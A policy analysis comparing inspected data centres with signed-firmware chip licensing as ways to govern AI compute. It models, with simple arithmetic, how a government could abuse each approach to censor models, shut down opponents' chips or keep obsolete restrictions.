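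The 2024 memo also said that flexHEG would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. A year later, Petrie and colleagues no longer expected this. They wrote that nobody could justify complete trust in a new enclosure, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owned the chips and where they were.

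## The same three abuses under each approach

Most real regimes would probably combine inspections with firmware, which makes it hard to tell which of them creates a particular danger. This section therefore uses an imaginary country whose government controls AI chips through either inspectors or signed firmware, but not both. The chips have a total capacity of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Under each approach, the government tries three abuses: banning models that produce political content it dislikes, shutting down an opponent's chips, and keeping restrictions after the reason for them has gone.

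Sastry and colleagues point out that control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, and that centralising it brings risks such as the suppression of dissent. Both approaches centralise some control, since inspection gives the government access to the buildings and firmware gives it a signing key.

### The imaginary country

The numbers here are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Under inspection:

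- 50 private data centres hold 20,000 H100-equivalents each;
- four government inspectors work at each site, 200 in total;
- inspectors can order a job to stop or the power to go off, but can do neither remotely;
- carrying out an order takes one inspector and one of the operator's employees at each site;
- clusters of up to 16 H100s elsewhere in the country are exempt, as in MIRI's draft treaty.

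Under firmware:

- 2,000 owners keep an average of 500 H100-equivalents each on their own premises;
- every chip needs a 30-day operating licence, and gets one only if it runs the latest signed update;
- a national office issues the licences and updates, and two custodians must sign each of them;
- two engineers write the updates.

In both versions a minister gives the orders, owners keep legal title to their chips, the courts and the press work normally at first, and no foreign state has a say. Assuming 2,000 owners makes the chips seem more dispersed than they would be, because even under on-chip control most of them would sit in large data centres.

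### Banning political content

Suppose the government wants to stop AI models from explaining the opposition's tax plan. It hardly needs chip controls to censor a public chatbot, since an official can type in a question and fine the company for the answer. The controls matter for owners who would ignore the fine or who run their models privately.

An AI chip can't easily tell what a model is writing about, because it multiplies large tables of numbers and the arithmetic looks much the same for a tax plan as for a cake recipe. Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips could recognise every dangerous computation, and "disfavoured political content" is no easier to define than dangerous computation.

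But a chip's firmware might identify a particular model by calculating a fingerprint of the model's numbers and comparing it with a list of banned models. An owner could get around this by changing one number slightly, which would change the fingerprint. A list of permitted models would work better for the government, because the chip would then refuse to run any altered version. Officials would test each model themselves and leave the ones they disliked off the list, so the chip would not need to detect political content.

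This would be a lot of work. If each of the 2,000 owners changed one model a week:

2,000 × 52 = 104,000 tests a year

A team of 20 officials would have to get through 5,200 tests each, so they would need to automate most of them.

Some of the technology exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that sign certificates stating which model produced an output, and notes that developers have already published a limited version of these certificates. It also warns that a model is difficult to identify if its owner has disguised it. A firmware ban is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it would work against a determined owner.

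Inspecting a data centre in person does not necessarily reveal more than monitoring on the chip, because the racks look the same whatever the models are writing. Power and network measurements can reveal the type of work. Ansari reports that software using them recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but recognising a tax plan would be much harder. Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chip could give the clearest view of its code and data, because external devices and staff have to infer what it is doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even reading all the data that enters and leaves a building would not reveal the data's full meaning.

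The inspectors would therefore need the operator's help or the right to test models. They would probably have that right already, because a safety regime would need it.

An official could also hide the abuse in a test. Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets an official test a model without seeing its inner workings or showing the owner the questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic. Suppose a safety test asks 1,000 questions about weapons, and a model has to refuse at least 990 to pass. An official replaces 20 of them with questions about the tax plan. A model that refuses every question about weapons and answers every question about tax will score 980 and fail, but the owner will learn only that it failed.

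Showing owners the questions would expose the trick but also help dishonest owners cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest researching whether published tests could establish what a hidden test measures. Until somebody solves this problem, a government could abuse hidden tests under either approach with little help beyond that of the person who writes the questions.

The abuse might even fall within a test's official purpose. Baker and colleagues' examples of rules that states could verify include using training data and filters that promote norms such as truthfulness. A government that decides for itself what is true could use the same checks against its critics.

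An open ban would need many more people under inspection:

Inspection: 1 minister + 20 testers + 50 sites × 2 people = 121

Firmware: 1 minister + 20 testers + 2 engineers + 2 custodians = 25

Outsiders would probably hear of an open ban within days under either approach, because owners would find that their models no longer ran. Stopping the ban would be easier under inspection. An operator's employee could refuse to halt a job, or a court could order the inspectors to leave the model alone, and the model could start running again the same day. Under firmware controls, the court would have to make the office sign a new list, and rollback protection would keep owners from returning to the old firmware in the meantime.

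Inspection also leaves small users alone, so a newspaper with a single server of eight H100s could run a model that the government had banned from all 50 data centres. The firmware would enforce the ban on that server too, unless the designers had found a reliable way to exempt small clusters. Baker and colleagues would verify only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because this limits government overreach.

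After repeal, the government would still have a record of who had tried to run which model. Sastry and colleagues warn that such records may attract bad actors. Under the firmware approach, the chips would also keep checking the list, and a later minister could shorten it again.

### Shutting down a company or a country

The next target is a company that supports the opposition and has 20,000 H100-equivalents. Under inspection, the chips are all in one building. The minister needs one inspector to give the order and one employee to cut the power, so three people are enough.

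Under the firmware approach, a wrongful refusal takes only two people. Both custodians must sign a licence, so the minister only has to persuade one of them not to. The two-signature rule stops a corrupt custodian from licensing smuggled chips, but it makes wrongful refusals easier. Harack and colleagues see the same problem in licensing systems where several parties must all sign, because each has a veto.

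The two approaches differ much more if the government wants to shut down every large data centre or every licensed chip in the country. Suppose that each person who has to help has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, independently of the others. If *n* people have to help, the chance that all of them comply quietly is 0.98ⁿ:

| Abuse | People needed under inspection | Chance that all comply quietly | People needed under firmware | Chance that all comply quietly |
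|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ban on political content | 121 | 9% | 25 | 60% |
| Shutdown of one company in one building | 3 | 94% | 2 | 96% |
| Shutdown of the whole country | 101 | 13% | 2 | 96% |

The need to involve many people protects the country as a whole, but it gives little protection to a company in a single building, where only 3 people would be involved. If the company spread its chips over ten facilities, that number would rise to 21, and the chance of quiet compliance would fall to 65 per cent.

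Licences are a slow weapon, though. If owners renew them evenly over the month, and the office stops signing a week before an election:

7 days ÷ 30 days ≈ 23 per cent of chips stopped by election day

With inspectors, a minister who had all 101 people on side could black out the data centres in an afternoon.

The company would notice either kind of shutdown on the first day, and outsiders would notice once its services failed. Under inspection, the employee who cut the power could say who had ordered it, and a judge could restore the power by ordering the inspectors to stand aside. A withheld licence would be harder to prove and to reverse.

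A softer penalty would help. Ansari describes a design from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip without a licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. The company would still have the equivalent of 200 H100s, perhaps enough to run a small service while it went to court, but not enough to keep most of its customers.

If a foreign exporter holds the signing key, it needs the same two people to shut down a company or the whole country, and neither answers to the victims' courts. Under physical consolidation, foreign inspectors could report a data centre or demand that it close, but its own staff would still control the power. Ansari notes that the IAEA has no power to disable nuclear facilities remotely. This advantage depends on the chips being in the state's own territory. Harack and colleagues point out that a state with computing capacity in a neutral country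 would lose it by leaving the agreement, and they consider a licensing system under another state's control politically similar.

O'Gara and colleagues see a benefit in being able to deactivate chips smuggled into a prohibited country, because an exporter could then keep selling to that country's neighbours. Aarne and Petrie suggest a version that would be harder to abuse, in which a chip would work only if it could prove that it was close enough to an authorised server. The server's owner could not single out one company's chips from others nearby. The design would protect a company better than a country, though, because the owner could presumably still switch off the server and stop every chip that depended on it.

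### Keeping restrictions that have outlived their reason

During a crisis, the government limits every cluster to 1,000 connected chips. Under physical consolidation, inspectors in the data centres make sure that only slow cables join one group of 1,000 chips to the next. Under on-chip control, the firmware enforces the limit. The crisis ends, but the government has come to like having no private competitor to its own AI laboratory.

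A government that wants to keep the restrictions in place doesn't have to impose anything new, so there is no order for anyone to refuse. The minister and 200 inspectors carry on as before under inspection, as do the minister and two custodians under firmware. Needing 200 inspectors offers little protection here, because they are doing a familiar job that they would lose if the restrictions ended, and they might even lobby to keep the restrictions.

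Cost would not put much pressure on the government either. If each inspector costs $150,000 a year, including travel and overheads:

200 × $150,000 = $30 million a year

The chips would cost about $31 billion at the price used in MIRI's draft, so inspection would cost about 0.1 per cent of that each year.

But the $30 million would give parliament a way to end the restrictions. If it refused to fund the inspectors, inspections would stop and the owners could install faster cables. Refusing to fund the licensing office would not free the chips, which would stop working as their licences expired. Parliament would also lose this option under inspection if the law required uninspected chips to stay switched off, as MIRI's draft does for chips that inspectors cannot verify.

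Inspection can also weaken without a vote. As fewer people believe in the restrictions, inspectors may visit less often or overlook a fast cable. This would be a problem while the restrictions still had a purpose, but it would help end them once they didn't. Firmware, by contrast, would continue to enforce an obsolete limit as strictly as before.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing either abuse, because continuing a restriction produces no visible change. Inspectors at 50 sites might at least prompt someone to ask why they were still there. But most of the 2,000 owners have fewer than 1,000 chips and might never encounter the firmware limit.

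### The six questions side by side

The answers below apply to the imaginary country, and the times are rough guesses.

| Question | Inspected facilities | Licensed chips with signed firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Who can tighten the rules? | The minister, if staff at each site carry out the order | The minister, with two engineers and two custodians |
| Who can repeal them? | The minister or parliament | The minister or parliament, if the office signs the change |
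| Who can remove the means of enforcement? | The minister or parliament, by sending the inspectors home | The office, with a last update that deletes the licence check; nobody, if the check is in the silicon |
| How fast is tightening? | Hours at one site, perhaps days at all 50 | Up to 30 days, as licences come up for renewal |
| How fast is repeal? | Hours to days | Hours to sign, then as long as owners take to install it |
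| How fast is removal? | Days for chips that never moved, months for the rest | Weeks or months for a well-tested update; the chip's lifetime for silicon |
| What does it cost, and who pays? | Taxpayers pay $30 million a year for inspectors; owners may pay to move chips | The office is cheap to run; owners bear the loss if it stops signing |
| How visible is it? | Staff on site see every order | Owners see every update, but not why a licence is late |
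| What remains after repeal? | The register, the test records and the right to inspect | The register, the application records, the key and the licence check |

Firmware does worst on removal and best on speed of repeal, where it roughly matches inspection if the office is willing to sign.

### Many hands or many owners

Defenders of inspection can argue that a government needs many people to misuse 50 buildings, and that the buildings are visible to the public. Half of the 100 people on site work for private operators and have their own reasons to object to a shutdown.

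However, a government can choose its inspectors, replace those who refuse and lie to the rest. An employee who hears that a model is helping terrorists may cut the power with a clear conscience. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about whistleblowers, whose usefulness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If the minister picked people so carefully that each had only a 0.2 per cent chance of refusing or talking:

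0.998¹⁰¹ ≈ 82 per cent

The chance of quietly shutting down the whole country would rise from 13 to 82 per cent with the same number of people. The many-hands argument is therefore strongest in a country that still has independent inspectors and employers, and it weakens as a government takes more control.

The case for on-chip control concerns what would happen after the regime falls. Under physical consolidation, its successor would find most of the country's computing capacity in 50 known buildings, with inspectors already inside. If the chips were dispersed, the successor would have to visit 2,000 owners to gather them, and the owners would keep their hardware and data until then.

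But owners could not use their chips for long without a working licensing office, and new rulers who took over that office would need the same two signatures as the old rulers. Dispersing the chips helps owners only if the chips keep working without anyone's signature. A firmware limit without licences would allow this, because the chips would keep running at their last permitted setting.

Harack and colleagues outline a system that would leave more power with owners. The owner would run its own data centre and produce cryptographic records of its work, and a neutral data centre would check those records without revealing the owner's secrets to anyone. Harack and colleagues argue that this avoids centralising power because the owner keeps control of its hardware and data. No current system does all of this, but they think existing hardware could come close.

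### Design choices that change the answer

Some of these results depend less on the choice between buildings and firmware than on details that negotiators might treat as secondary.

An expiry date harms owners if it ends a licence the chip needs to run, but helps them if it ends a restriction. Suppose the firmware dropped the limit of 1,000 connected chips after two years unless parliament and the supreme court both signed a renewal with their own keys. A minister who wanted to keep an obsolete limit would need both signatures, and if either body refused, the limit would end without any official having to act. On-chip control would then do better than inspection against the third abuse, because inspectors might keep inspecting after their legal authority had expired. The expiry date would offer no protection if the minister held all the keys and could renew the limit alone.

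Who can refuse a licence matters just as much. The licensing office and a court could each hold a key, with both signatures required for a new restriction but only one for a licence. The minister could then shut down a company only if both the office and the court refused to sign. An international agreement could go further and give outsiders no veto. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state's own chips approve its licences while foreign verifiers monitor all communication with those chips. The verifiers would know about every licence but could not withhold one, which would remove the risk of a foreign shutdown. However, the state could leave the agreement with all its hardware still working, as Harack and colleagues note of licensing systems under a state's own control. This arrangement would also not protect a company from its own government, unless the company had its own licensing chips.

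A switch in the silicon makes removal extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For the imaginary country:

1,000,000 × $30,000 = $30 billion

By contrast, deleting a firmware check would take only an update.

Inspection loses the advantage of being easier to undo if the government takes chips out of use. If the government destroyed half of them, owners would have to spend $15 billion to replace them, and withdrawing the inspectors would not bring them back. If it stored them for several years, owners would get back working chips that had lost most of their value. A firmware limit that slowed the same chips for the same period would do less lasting damage, because owners could still use them in the meantime.

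The inspected data centres protect people only while they are privately owned. If the government bought all 50, the 50 employees who might have refused to cut the power would work for the minister. The former owners would have no staff on site, and they would not get their chips back when the restrictions ended.
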